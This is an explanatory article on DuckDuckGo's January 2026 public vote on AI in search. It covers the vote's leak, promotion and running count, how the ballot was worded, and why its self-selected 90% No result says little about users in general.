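# DuckDuckGo's January 2026 public vote on AI in search

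## AI answers in search and DuckDuckGo's approach to them

The American search company DuckDuckGo held an open web vote, "Yes AI or No AI?", from 16 to 26 January 2026 and received 175,354 votes. The company's results page, quoted by audience_mem in *DuckDuckGo's Public Vote Shows 90% Opposition to AI Integration in Search*, showed 90% voting No and 10% voting Yes.

For decades, search engines answered queries with a ranked list of links. Since 2023, search companies have increasingly put text generated by a large language model above those links. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a huge body of writing and uses them to produce new text. An AI answer is any such text on a search results page, whatever the company calls it.

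### How a search engine produces an AI answer

To produce an AI answer, a search engine's ranking system first looks through the engine's index, a stored record of the web, for recent pages relevant to the user's query. The system then passes material from those pages to a language model, which uses it to write a short response. The search engine displays the response with links to pages that support it. Google calls this method retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, in its guide for website owners. The method is meant to make responses more accurate, because a language model without retrieval can draw only on its training, which may be out of date or wrong.

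Google's system can also widen the search before the model writes an answer. The model generates several related queries from the original one, and the system runs them all at once, a step Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the extra queries might look for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

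When DuckDuckGo launched its first AI answers, it warned that its software might select the wrong sentences from a source and miss the important ones, that the source itself might be mistaken, and that some questions are too complex for a short summary. Google warns users in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that its AI answers "can and will make mistakes". The links are there partly so that readers can check the answers.

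### AI Overviews and AI Mode

One of Google's two products of this kind is the AI Overview, an AI answer that Google usually places above the links. By March 2025 more than a billion people were using AI Overviews, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, generates them. They do not appear on every search. Google says it shows one when it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. Google tries to keep AI Overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and it may leave them out for breaking news.

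Google's AI Mode is a separate, conversational page where an AI reply replaces the usual list of links. Users can ask follow-up questions without repeating the context, so someone who has asked for a comparison of cats and dogs can then ask which one lives longer. Google says AI Mode divides a question into subtopics and searches for them simultaneously. When Google introduced it in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, people had to opt in and then click to reach it. But AI Overviews appear on the ordinary results page without the user asking for them, so the complaint about having no choice applies most strongly to them.

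Estimates differ on how many searches produced an AI Overview by January 2026. Semrush, a firm that sells search-marketing software, examined more than 10 million keywords and found AI Overviews on 6.49% of them in January 2025, nearly 25% in July and 15.69% in November. BrightEdge, another marketing firm, found them on about 31% of the queries it tracked in February 2025 and about 48% a year later, according to SQ Magazine. Keyword lists are a poor guide to what people see because a rare phrase can count as much as a common one. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded real searches by Americans using Chrome on desktop computers. Roughly 41% of the 68,089 searches in that experiment triggered an AI Overview, according to *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a marketing firm's blog post about the paper.

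Much of the disagreement probably comes from the mix of queries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) tested 55,393 trending queries on Google in March and April 2026 and found an AI Overview on only 13.7%. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, which implies that only about 8% of the queries were questions. If half had been questions, the same two rates would have given an overall figure of about 37%, close to what Agarwal and Sen observed.

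At the time of the vote, AI Overviews probably appeared on between a sixth and a half of all Google searches, and on well over half of searches phrased as questions. The overall share has probably risen since then. In July 2026, Similarweb, which measures web traffic, put it at about 43% and Semrush put it at about 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

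Google gave these users no setting to turn an AI feature off permanently. In a December 2024 version of its help page, Google classed AI Overviews as a core feature of Search, like knowledge panels (the boxes of facts that accompany some results), and stated that users could not turn such features off. The statement was still there in June 2026, so it very likely held in January 2026 as well. Google did offer a Web filter, which reduces the results to plain text links, but users can select it only after performing a search and must select it again for the next one. The "AI in Search" switch in Labs, Google's testing area, controls early access to new experiments and does not remove AI Overviews.

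### DuckDuckGo's business and its users

DuckDuckGo is a much smaller company whose main selling point is privacy. Gabriel Weinberg, still its chief executive, founded it in 2008, and it promises not to collect its users' search histories. It earns most of its money from advertising. According to DuckDuckGo's *Private ads on our search engine*, the company matches ads to the results page rather than the person, so anyone who searches for cars sees ads for cars. Microsoft's advertising network handles most of the ad clicks. DuckDuckGo also sells a subscription that bundles a virtual private network, two services that deal with the misuse of personal data, and access to more advanced AI models. It therefore has a commercial interest both in AI and in offering people a way to avoid it, the two options in its public vote.

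DuckDuckGo has a small share of searches, usually estimated from StatCounter's data on the visits that search engines send to other websites. According to the StatCounter figures in MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), DuckDuckGo had 0.74% of the worldwide market in September 2026 and Google had 89.94%. In the United States, DuckDuckGo averaged 1.73% over the first nine months of the year. Its worldwide share was similar soon after the vote, at 0.76% in March, according to Search Engine Journal. DuckDuckGo tells advertisers it has more than 30 million users in the United States and more than 100 million worldwide. Outsiders can hardly check those numbers because the company has a policy of not tracking individuals.

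DuckDuckGo's users probably differ from Google's. Most deliberately chose DuckDuckGo, often by changing their browser's default search engine, and many did so because they distrust companies that collect data. TweakTown's *'AI should be a choice. Here's where you stand'* argued that the result was no great surprise because people who value privacy above all are unlikely to trust an AI system with their searches. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about motives, and it leaves out the DuckDuckGo users who like AI and want a private way to use it, a group the company has courted since 2023.

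### DuckDuckGo's AI features before the vote

Weinberg recalled in DuckDuckGo's podcast *Duck Tales* (2026), dated nine days before the vote opened, that his team began work on AI answers as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team first aimed to improve the Wikipedia excerpts that appeared on about a tenth of DuckDuckGo's results pages, because users had asked to see the answer to their question instead of the article's opening lines. In March 2023 the company launched DuckAssist, which found relevant sentences in Wikipedia and used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic to summarise them. Users could disable it from the start. DuckDuckGo had extended it to other sources by July 2024 and later renamed it Search Assist.

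Search Assist is DuckDuckGo's equivalent of the AI Overview. It generates a brief answer with links to one or two sources, and users choose how often they see it: often, sometimes, on demand or never. The default is "sometimes", according to DuckDuckGo's help pages, so people who have never opened the settings still see AI answers. By January 2026 the company was showing them on roughly a quarter of searches.

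In *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google's AI Overviews*, Weinberg writes that Search Assist's first answer is usually two short sentences, because less text leaves less room for invention. If DuckDuckGo doubts that the answer is better than the ordinary results, it places the answer further down the page or drops it. The source links are always visible. DuckDuckGo also gathers material for Search Assist with a separate crawler, the program that fetches web pages, so publishers can withdraw from the AI answers and remain in the search results. Weinberg is describing a rival's product, but anyone who uses both search engines can verify most of these points.

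Duck.ai, the company's other AI product, is a chat service that people can use without running a search. It began in 2024 as DuckDuckGo AI Chat and left its test phase as Duck.ai in March 2025. Users choose among models from several makers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and need no account. DuckDuckGo proxies each message, which means it removes the user's IP address and sends the message to the model's maker from its own. According to DuckDuckGo's *Private, Useful, and Optional AI*, neither DuckDuckGo nor the makers train models on the chats, and the makers must delete any stored chats within 30 days.

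By the company's own measures, users liked these features. Weinberg called Search Assist the highest-rated feature of DuckDuckGo's search and wrote that Duck.ai had the best satisfaction scores the company had seen for a new feature. Yet the public vote went nine to one against AI. DuckDuckGo's way of gathering feedback may help explain the difference. Because it does not track behaviour, it relies heavily on people who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down next to an answer, and anyone who has set Search Assist to "never" has no answer to rate.

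### The No-AI and Yes-AI pages

In 2025 DuckDuckGo extended the idea of optional AI from its own features to the images in its search results. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo users can now block AI images from search results* reported that on 14 July the company announced a filter that hides AI-generated images. The filter uses blocklists that volunteers maintain, and it misses some images. A week later Dataconomy's *DuckDuckGo now lets you hide all AI generated images* (2025) described the No-AI page, a version of the search engine with its own web address that turned on the image filter, disabled the AI summaries and hid the links to Duck.ai. Users could bookmark this page instead of changing their settings.

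The No-AI page was therefore about six months old when the vote began. Some press reports called it new, probably because of the founder's announcement. In *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question*, Weinberg presented the No-AI page and a counterpart, the Yes-AI page, as "two new versions of our search engine". In another episode of DuckDuckGo's *Duck Tales*, recorded during the vote, his staff explained more precisely that the No-AI page already existed and that the company had redesigned it for the campaign. They said that people were already using the page and talking about it, which helped inspire the vote.

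Both pages use the same search engine with different settings, and a user can choose either set of settings, or anything in between, on the ordinary site.

| | Ordinary DuckDuckGo (default) | No-AI page | Yes-AI page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Assist | Sometimes | Off | Often |
| Duck.ai | Buttons on the search pages | No buttons | Prominent on the homepage |
| Filter for AI images | Off | On | Off |

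DuckDuckGo cannot promise results free of AI-generated content, even on its No-AI page. It says it will filter such content "as best we can". Apart from the image filter and the missing AI features, searches on the page work as they do on the main site, so the links can presumably still lead to articles written by a language model.

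## How the vote was run, promoted and counted

DuckDuckGo redesigned the search pages before its staff decided to hold a vote, and the billboards also came later. In a *Duck Tales* episode that the company recorded on Wednesday 21 January, while voting was still open, Mary McGee, a senior brand director, and Kamyl Bazbaz, who runs communications and policy, described how the campaign developed. McGee traced it to the summer of 2025, when the response to the No-AI page convinced the staff that people wanted a choice about AI and that other companies were not giving them one. The team gave each page a large "yes" or "no" so that visitors would know which version they were on.

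### The early discovery of the ballot

DuckDuckGo planned to open the vote on Monday 19 January. Before then it put the new No-AI page online, partly to test how links to it would look on social media. Anyone who moved the pointer over the page's large logo could see a hidden link to the ballot. On Friday 16 January someone found the link and shared it on the social network Bluesky. McGee thought about 10,000 votes arrived within an hour or two. By Monday there were almost 50,000, and Bazbaz said the company had not yet promoted the vote.

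The link also reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In a copy of the thread on the website frontpage, the ballot's address was duckduckgo.com/vote; the later campaign used VoteYesOrNoAI.com. A user called kbazbaz, presumably Bazbaz, replied for DuckDuckGo that people had found the ballot early and that it would launch on Monday.

Accounts of the vote give two start dates because people found it before the official launch. DuckDuckGo's final results include these early votes and run from 16 January, but Weinberg's "Today we officially launched" refers to the Monday. Search marketer Youngblood's blog post *DuckDuckGo’s “Yes or No AI” Survey Campaign* mistakenly gives a third date, 23 January, which was the day he began recording the count.

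More than a quarter of the final votes were cast before the launch, after DuckDuckGo put the link on a page for people who avoid AI and Bluesky users shared it. One commenter on Hacker News cited a Bluesky post as an example of how such polls encourage people to pile in on one side. Weinberg similarly said in a March 2026 episode of DuckDuckGo's podcast that the poll "went viral in the No AI community", which he thought few companies had ever addressed.

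### The official campaign

From Monday the company promoted the vote by publishing Weinberg's blog post and its prepared social media posts, putting up billboards, and working with creators (people who make videos and posts for an online following). McGee hoped the creators would add the nuance that a yes-or-no question left out, for example by explaining that they wanted AI for some tasks but not others.

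DuckDuckGo also announced the vote on Reddit. Cyber Daily's *DuckDuckGo asks, and the people answer* (2026) reproduced the announcement, which began by asking whether anyone had given readers a choice about AI. DuckDuckGo acknowledged that some people want AI and that many are unsure, but said AI can seem to serve "someone else's vision of the future, not yours". Readers who came to the ballot from Reddit had therefore just read a complaint about how companies introduce AI.

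The company also asked the question in a separate poll on the social network X. The financial news site Barchart reported that 85% of respondents to that poll chose No, but did not report how many people took part. Its figure of more than 110,000 responses refers to the main vote.

### Casting a vote

Visitors to the ballot page could choose only "YES AI" or "NO AI". DuckDuckGo urged undecided visitors to choose anyway, according to a commenter in a second Hacker News thread copied by frontpage. The page showed the running vote total and each side's percentage. After voting, people received a link to the version of the search engine that matched their answer, either the No-AI page or the Yes-AI page. One voter in the thread realised only then that DuckDuckGo was running the ballot.

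Anyone on the web could vote. A company representative told TechSpot that DuckDuckGo had run the vote without tracking and so had no practical way to tell its own users from other voters. A Hacker News commenter who looked for tracking cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a browser, found none.

Weinberg's launch post described a live vote "tallied anonymously by country and U.S. state". The company presumably inferred each voter's rough location from their internet connection, which it could do without identifying anyone. It does not appear to have published the geographic results. The text of the closed ballot page, as shared by audience_mem, contains only the dates, the total and the two percentages. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of the votes came from the United States. Knowing that share would help them compare the result with American surveys.

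DuckDuckGo does not appear to have said publicly whether it blocked repeat votes. One Hacker News commenter claimed that a simple script could vote thousands of times, but gave no evidence that anyone had done this. Websites can only roughly limit repeat votes in an anonymous poll. They can leave a marker in the voter's browser, which the voter can delete, or accept one vote from each internet address, which shuts out other people in the same home or office and does not stop someone who switches networks.

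The total of 175,354 is therefore a number of votes, and the number of people may be smaller. Repeat voting would have had to be very heavy to create the large No majority. If only 80% of the genuine votes were No, raising that share to the published 90% would have taken about 88,000 false No votes, half of the total. A script could in principle have added that many, and the published counts are too far apart in time to reveal a sudden burst. Scripts could also have added false Yes votes.

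### The running count

DuckDuckGo has not released a day-by-day record, but its staff, journalists and people following the vote noted the count at several points.

| When | Votes | Share voting No | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January, an hour or two after discovery | about 10,000 | not recorded | DuckDuckGo |
| Before the official launch | not recorded | 96% | frontpage |
| Around the launch on 19 January | over 40,000 | 93% | frontpage |
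| Reported 21 January | 61,487 | 93% | Cyber Daily |
| 21 January | over 85,000 | 93% | DuckDuckGo |
| 22 January | over 110,000 | over 90% | Barchart |
| 23 January, 10 pm US Central time | 157,927 | 90% | Youngblood |
| 24 January, 1 am US Central time | 159,014 | 90% | Youngblood |
| Final, 26 January | 175,354 | 90% | audience_mem |

The two totals for 21 January can both be correct. Cyber Daily is an Australian publication, and Sydney is 16 hours ahead of New York in January, so its reporter probably saw the ballot most of a day before McGee and Bazbaz recorded their podcast.

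Voting was heaviest in the middle of the campaign. About 73,000 votes, over 40% of the total, arrived between the podcast recording on Wednesday and 10 pm on Friday. Voting then slowed. Youngblood's two readings of the count, taken three hours apart, differ by 1,087 votes, and about 16,000 more arrived before the vote closed on Monday.

The No share fell during the vote. McGee said on the podcast that the split had stayed at about 93 to 7 since the beginning, but several Hacker News users had seen 96 to 4 before the launch. The share fell again after Wednesday. If 93% of the first 85,000 votes and 90% of all 175,354 were No, then roughly 78,800 of the last 90,000 were No, or about 87%.

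The ballot page rounded its percentages, so this estimate is approximate. A displayed 93% could be anything from 92.5% to 93.5%, and a displayed 90% anything from 89.5% to 90.5%. Given those ranges, the later No share was between about 86% and 89%. Neither rounding nor chance can explain the fall, since chance would move the share in groups this large by only a fraction of a percentage point.

Most or all of the fall in the No share had happened by Friday night. The same calculation with Youngblood's first reading gives a No share of about 87% for votes cast between Wednesday and Friday. Because the percentages are rounded, the No share among the 17,400 votes after that could be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%, so it's unclear whether the trend continued.

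The most likely explanation for the fall in the No share is a change in who was voting. The first voters came largely through Bluesky and the No-AI page. Later ones could also have come from news reports, billboards, creators or X, where opinion may have been less one-sided. The 85% No in the separate X poll fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence without a vote count. Alternatively, people who like AI may have seen the lopsided total and tried to reduce it, or someone may have run a script to vote Yes. The fall does not show that anyone changed their mind about AI, because the later votes presumably came mostly from different people. It also does not show that the result was approaching the opinion of the general public, because the later voters had also chosen to take part and could differ from everyone else.

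The No share was highest before DuckDuckGo published any of its announcements, which is evidence against the suspicion that the company's publicity produced the No majority. The announcements were sympathetic to people who felt that AI had been forced on them, and may have swayed some voters.

In March, Weinberg recalled the overall split as "like 85-15, something like that", but the published result was 90 to 10. He may have been thinking of the X poll.

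### DuckDuckGo's aims and its commercial interest

McGee said the company had no agenda and the vote was never about either side winning. The staff wanted to start a conversation about what people expect from technology and to make the case that AI should be optional. She argued that even people who love AI probably want to decide when and how they use it.

DuckDuckGo had settled on that conclusion before the votes came in. The Reddit announcement told readers that their answer, "whatever it is", would help show that choice matters. The company could have made the same argument after a landslide for Yes by pointing to the minority who still wanted a way out. After the vote closed, the page carried the headline "AI should be a choice. Here's where you stand", although the ballot had not asked whether AI should be a choice. *Duckduckgo poll shows that people against AI* (jarvis, 2026), a post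 on a privacy forum, preserves the headline in a link preview.

In March, Weinberg described a narrower purpose for the vote. He said people with worries about AI had not had much of a voice, and he wanted a technology company to be seen listening to them. He described the vote as a rough gauge of opinion. He had suspected that opponents of AI would be keener to vote, because the rest of the industry already caters to enthusiasts, who therefore have little reason to make a point. He also said the company had not really aimed the poll at its own users, and that when it asked them separately, the split was closer to 50–50.

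The vote was also advertising. A brand director helped lead it, and voters on both sides next saw a link to a DuckDuckGo product. Bazbaz liked the campaign because it felt like something only DuckDuckGo could do, and he contrasted its approach with Google's. Many Hacker News commenters saw the vote as marketing, and some admired it. One suggested that reaching out to passionate opponents of AI could be "the killer marketing move of 2026".

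Another commenter called the vote "effectively a push poll", which usually means persuasion disguised as a survey, and complained that it would change nothing about DuckDuckGo. The label fits the Reddit announcement better than the ballot, which asked a plain question. The complaint that nothing would change was fair. TechSpot presented the two search pages as the company's way of honouring the result, but both were online before the vote had finished, and users could already turn the AI features off. On the ballot page, after voting closed, DuckDuckGo promised only that AI would remain optional, whatever people had chosen.

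A large No majority was useful to DuckDuckGo but did not suit all of its business, since the company also sells access to AI models. Bazbaz said on the podcast that the company's own surveys and other research showed that AI answers improved its search results. He saw no contradiction in developing both AI features and a page without them. Still, the No side brought the more obvious commercial benefit. Weinberg reported "a decent uptake" of the No-AI page in March, and Gizmodo later reported that DuckDuckGo was gaining users after presenting itself as the home of AI-free search.

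This interest is not evidence that the company misreported the count. The figures that outsiders copied from the ballot page during the campaign are consistent with one another and with the final result. But they all come from DuckDuckGo's own counter, and the company has not published the data others would need to check it.

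## What voters were asked and what a No could mean

DuckDuckGo asked voters about AI without mentioning search. The ballot page carried the line "Live AI Vote! Are you YES or NO?", according to a commenter in frontpage's copy of a Hacker News thread, and its two options were "YES AI" and "NO AI". In its Reddit announcement, which Cyber Daily reprinted, the company asked, "Where do you stand on AI?" In his launch post, Weinberg asked only, "Where do you stand?" DuckDuckGo did not define AI in any of these places or explain what voters would be accepting or refusing.

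DuckDuckGo's question, "Are you YES or NO?", also invited people to take a side more than to judge a product. A survey would normally ask whether respondents want something specific, such as AI summaries at the top of a results page. One Hacker News commenter asked, "What does either option even mean?" Another joked that anyone voting No would also have to give up route-finding and scheduling software, since people used to call those AI.

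Voters could still have worked out that the vote was about search, depending on how they reached it. Those who found the link on the No-AI page were already on a search page, and Weinberg's post described both versions of the search engine. But the Reddit announcement did not mention search.

### Four opinions behind a No

A voter could have been judging at least four different things.

| What the voter is judging | Possible meaning of No | Possible meaning of Yes |
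|---|---|---|
| AI in general | It does more harm than good | It does more good than harm |
| AI answers in search | Search engines should show only links | AI answers are a useful part of search |
| Consent | Companies should not turn AI on without asking | AI should be there for people who choose it |
| Present quality | The answers are wrong too often | The answers are good enough to use |

One person can hold several of these opinions, but each calls for a different response from a search company. People who think AI is harmful may object to a search engine that offers it, even if they can turn it off. People who want only links need a way to turn off AI answers permanently. Showing AI answers only on request would satisfy people who object to getting them without consent. People who find the answers unreliable might change their minds if the answers improved.

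People expressed all of these views in online discussions of the ballot. The discussions cannot show how common each view is, because very few voters commented and the forums attract people who care about privacy or software. Many commenters also did not say how they had voted.

Some people objected to AI as a whole. A participant in jarvis's thread on a privacy forum reported blocking or disabling AI "anywhere and anytime I can", and said this was because they didn't understand the technology. In *Are You Yes or No, on AI.. DuckDuck Poll*, a thread on the forum of the operating system EndeavourOS, people complained that AI was raising the price of computer hardware, threatening jobs and using huge amounts of electricity. Removing every AI answer from a search engine would do very little about these problems.

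Another member of the privacy forum uses AI for coding, research overviews and writing, but does not want it in a web browser or search engine. The ballot had no option for this combination. This person would naturally have voted Yes if they read the question as being about AI in general, and No if they read it as being about search.

Others objected mainly to companies adding AI without asking them. Search Engine World's *It’s Official, Users HATE AI Search! 90% Want to Turn it Off* quotes a Reddit user who is "pro-AI" but does not want it "jammed down my throat" and will look for it when they need it. An EndeavourOS forum member answered the ballot question with "Yes (and No)", explaining that AI can be great "when it's your choice" and that the No was for Microsoft's Copilot, Google and Apple pushing it on users. A Hacker News commenter said "no" to anything they had not asked for, AI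 or not.

One person replying to very_well_lost's *DuckDuckGo poll says 90% responders don't want AI*, a post on the discussion site Lemmy, also complained about quality. They wrote that their colleagues never read past the AI answer, and that every answer those colleagues quoted on a technical problem had been wrong. Another commenter did not mind the answers but thought they should not appear on every search.

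A Yes was just as ambiguous. One voter on the privacy forum chose Yes and praised how Kagi, a paid search engine, uses AI, because it shows an AI answer only when a query ends with a question mark. But this voter firmly rejected the AI features in Microsoft's products, X and WhatsApp. A Hacker News commenter who had used AI for years, mostly for programming, voted No because that was closer than Yes to what they did. Both use AI for technical work and have reservations about it, yet they cast opposite votes.

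Privacy could divide people in the same way. A commenter on Weinberg's post liked focused replies better than a long list of links, but thought the real choice was "Yes or No to Privacy", because AI companies collect what people type. The commenter said Yes to AI from a company that does not collect that data.

### What a forced choice does to the answers

DuckDuckGo gave voters no way to answer "it depends" or "don't know". Many survey organisations leave out "don't know" because earlier research found that the option lets people who have an opinion avoid the effort of working it out. The argument for including it is that people with no opinion will otherwise invent one.

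Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the effect of offering a "don't know" option on 4,810 Americans from an online panel. Everyone got the same eight questions about political issues such as the minimum wage and the estate tax, with two opposing answers to choose from. A random half also got a "don't know" option, and they chose it or skipped the question 15% of the time. The other half could skip questions too, but did so only 10 times out of 19,240, or 0.05%. So almost everyone who sees only two options picks one, including people who would have said "don't know" if they could.

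When people were given the extra option of "don't know", average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8%, and majority support disappeared on three of the eight questions. On the estate tax, 38.5% of people chose "don't know", compared with about 6% to 13% on most other issues. But among people who gave an opinion, the balance between the two sides moved by only about one percentage point on average, too little to rule out chance.

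These figures suggest that a "don't know" option in DuckDuckGo's vote would have shrunk both sides without changing which was larger. If 15% of voters had chosen it, in equal proportion from each side, No would have fallen from 90% to 76.5% and Yes from 10% to 8.5%. The share of unsure voters may have been below 15%, because people without an opinion could close the page. But DuckDuckGo also told them, "Not sure yet? That's okay — vote anyway!"

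Unsure voters could have made the No share look too small. Elkjær and Wlezien found signs that people who knew little about politics were guessing on some questions, which pulled their answers toward an even split. If DuckDuckGo's unsure voters had also guessed, the No share among people with a real opinion would have been above 90%.

"It depends" fits most of the commenters better than "don't know", because they had a view that was neither Yes nor No. In a talk at the University of Michigan, *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys*, Suzer Gurtekin (2022) reported that between 11% and 49% of respondents in telephone surveys choose a middle answer to a two-sided question when the interviewer offers one, although they would not volunteer it.

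One Hacker News commenter argued that everyone in the middle would have defaulted to No. The Kagi user who voted Yes is an exception, but the claim is useful as an extreme case. If between 11% and 49% of DuckDuckGo's voters had wanted a middle option and all of them had settled for No, then offering that option would have reduced No to between 41% and 79% of the vote and left Yes at 10%. No would still have beaten Yes by at least four to one, but it might not have had a majority. The share who wanted a middle option was probably nearer the low end of Suzer Gurtekin's range, because people who seek out a ballot on AI tend to have firm opinions about it.

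Weinberg later combined several surveys and usage records in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (2026) and concluded that about a third of Americans actively use AI, a third use it occasionally and a third never do. Some regular users are worried about AI, so use does not necessarily mean approval. Still, an occasional user had no obvious side to take in a vote with only two options.

The exact wording probably mattered as well. The polling company YouGov experimented with questions that ask people which of two statements is closer to their opinion. It found that when both statements appeal to people, a small change in wording can move a large group from one side to the other. "Yes AI" and "No AI" both appeal to someone who wants AI only on request, since each describes part of what they want.

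Search Assist already had four settings, from "often" to "never", that would have made better answer options. A ballot with those options would have named the product and separated people who want no AI answers from people who want to ask for them.

### The company's reasons for a simple question

DuckDuckGo's staff knew the question was crude. McGee said on DuckDuckGo's podcast during the vote, "The question is really simple, yes or no, and obviously the answers aren't simple." She hoped that voters, and not only the creators, would explain their answers on social media.

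In March, Weinberg called the choice "a bit of a binary kind of thing" on another episode of DuckDuckGo's podcast. His colleague Zac Pappis, who runs the company's user research, said that most people are not in an "absolutist camp" and would accept AI for some purposes. Pappis partly assumed this, reasoning that opinions probably follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle. He also said that survey respondents who avoid AI features mostly asked for the right to opt out, disclosure, and a way to trace their data. He described these as demands for control and said that none of them amounts to "no AI".

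The simple question succeeded in starting a discussion, including long threads in which people explained the distinctions that the ballot left out. But those explanations were scattered across social media. The results page showed only two percentages, and journalists reported those.

McGee also concluded from the vote that people are not getting what they want from technology companies. At least for those who voted, this is better supported than the claim that people reject AI in search, because someone who voted No over jobs, links, consent or errors is unhappy with what companies currently provide.

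### From "90% of votes" to "90% of users"

The published result is that 90% of votes were for "NO AI". To get from there to "90% of users reject AI in search", a reader has to assume four more things:

1. Each vote came from a different person.
2. The voters were DuckDuckGo's users, or at least had the same opinions as its users.
3. Voters understood "AI" to mean AI in search.
4. A No vote meant that the voter wanted AI gone.

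Repeat voting is unlikely to explain so large a majority, but DuckDuckGo could not tell its own users from other voters, so assumptions about who voted have little support.

The case for reading "AI" as AI in search is stronger. A search company ran the vote and promoted it alongside two search pages. People who oppose AI in general probably oppose it in search too, so the vaguer question makes little difference for them. However, one voter learned only afterwards that DuckDuckGo ran the ballot, and many commenters immediately raised jobs, art or hardware prices. The confusion could have moved the result in either direction. A person who voted No because of job losses might still find AI answers useful in search, and a person who likes AI but doesn't want it in a search engine might have voted Yes.

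The assumption that No meant rejection is harder to defend. Taken literally, "NO AI" does mean rejection, and No voters received a link to a search page without AI features. But the Reddit announcement and Weinberg's post both began with "AI is everywhere. Did anyone give you a choice?" Many people can honestly answer no to that question and still want to use AI. A majority of all voters rejected AI in search outright only if at least 56% of No voters meant exactly that. The two published percentages don't show whether they did.

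### How headlines worded the result

Headline writers filled these gaps in different ways.

| Headline | Who said no | What they said no to |
|---|---|---|
| PCWorld, as shared by very_well_lost | "responders" | AI |
| TweakTown | DuckDuckGo users | AI |
| TechSpot | DuckDuckGo users | AI |
| audience_mem | not stated | AI in search |
| Cyber Daily | people | AI in search |
| Youngblood | consumers | AI in search |
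| Search Engine World | users | AI search |

PCWorld's headline is the closest to the published result because it refers only to those who responded and does not add "in search". TweakTown and TechSpot both described the voters as DuckDuckGo users, but TweakTown's article took No to be only about AI in the company's search engine, while TechSpot's took it to mean that people "don't want to deal with any AI features at all".

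Youngblood's "90% of Consumers" goes furthest beyond the vote count, because it depends on all four assumptions and also extends the result from one company's users to the general public. Search Engine World wrote that users "HATE" AI search, but the ballot did not measure how strongly voters felt. The second half of its headline, "90% Want to Turn it Off", is closer to what many of the commenters asked for, since a person can want an off switch and still use the feature sometimes.

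## Who voted and what a large self-selected vote can show

A DuckDuckGo representative told TechSpot that the company does not know how many of the 175,354 votes came from its own users. The vote therefore does not support headlines about "90% of DuckDuckGo users."

DuckDuckGo could have learned more without tracking anyone. It could have added a second question asking which search engine voters normally used, then reported the results for its own users and other voters separately. It could also have shown the ballot alongside a random sample of searches on its site, since sampling searches does not require knowing who typed them.

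Weinberg's figure of roughly 50–50 for the company's own users comes from a separate poll. He did not give the poll's wording, date or number of respondents on DuckDuckGo's podcast, so the figure is only a rough guide.

If DuckDuckGo's users are roughly evenly split on AI, that undermines TweakTown's explanation that the result reflects the kind of people who use DuckDuckGo. A random sample of those users would have produced a No share of about 50%, and the other 40 points would have come from who chose to vote.

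### How the voters selected themselves

To be counted, a person had to see the link, click on it and choose a side. Some voters then passed the link on. Selection bias arises when people with one opinion are more likely than others to take these steps.

Whether people saw the link depended on where they spent time online. People who took most of their questions to a chatbot had little reason to be on the No-AI page or in the Bluesky circles where the link first spread.

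Clicking and voting took little effort, but people still needed a motive, and Weinberg thought AI enthusiasts lacked one. Nonvoters probably included many people who read an AI answer when it is useful and otherwise don't think about the subject. People who liked AI also arrived to find their side losing by about nine to one or worse, and some may have seen no point in voting.

Sharing can widen a small difference between the sides. McGee said on DuckDuckGo's podcast that the leaked ballot was "championed by the people we were trying to have the conversation for". People's followers tend to hold similar opinions, so a No voter's post mostly recruits more No voters. Suppose every ten No voters bring in eight more, every ten Yes voters bring in four, and the new voters on each side recruit at the same rate as those before them. The first 100 voters on each side would eventually become 500 No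 voters and about 167 Yes voters, so a twofold difference in recruiting would produce a threefold difference in votes.

The effects of the stages multiply, so differences that are not extreme can produce a lopsided vote. Suppose a population is evenly divided about AI. If No supporters are 1.5 times as likely to see the original link and twice as likely to click and vote, they cast three votes for every Yes vote. If sharing then triples that ratio, they cast nine.

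No votes outnumbered Yes votes by 24 to 1 before the launch but by about 7 to 1 after 21 January, which suggests that something like this happened.

### Why more votes do not help

A random sample can be wrong by chance, and the likely error shrinks as the sample grows. If DuckDuckGo had drawn 175,354 people at random and 90% had said No, the 95% margin of error would have been 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 175,354), or about 0.14 percentage points. With 1,000 people, it would have been about 1.9 points.

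Selection bias does not shrink as the number of votes grows. If No supporters are nine times as likely to vote as Yes supporters in an evenly divided population, the result will be about 90% No after 1,000 votes and still about 90% No after a million. Doubling DuckDuckGo's total would have cut the calculated margin of error from 0.14 points to 0.10, but it would not have reduced a 40-point error like the one in this example.

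In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He compares sampling to tasting soup. A spoonful is enough to judge a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred. In a survey, random selection serves the purpose of stirring, and a larger sample is a poor substitute for it.

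### Meng's formula for the error

Meng's paper grew out of an agency's question about whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records covering 80% of it. To answer it, he derived a formula for the gap between any dataset's average and the true population average.

For a yes-or-no vote, the derivation starts by giving every person in the population two numbers. One is 1 if the person voted and 0 if not. The other is 1 if the person's opinion is No and 0 if it is Yes. The true No share is the average of the opinion numbers over everybody, while the published share is their average over the voters alone. The difference between these averages equals the covariance of the two numbers (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the share of the population that voted. Writing the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations gives:

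error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that voted. The spread of opinion, σ, is 0.5 when people are evenly divided and falls to zero when they all agree. The correlation between voting and opinion is ρ (rho). If No supporters and Yes supporters vote at the same rate, ρ is zero and so is the error.

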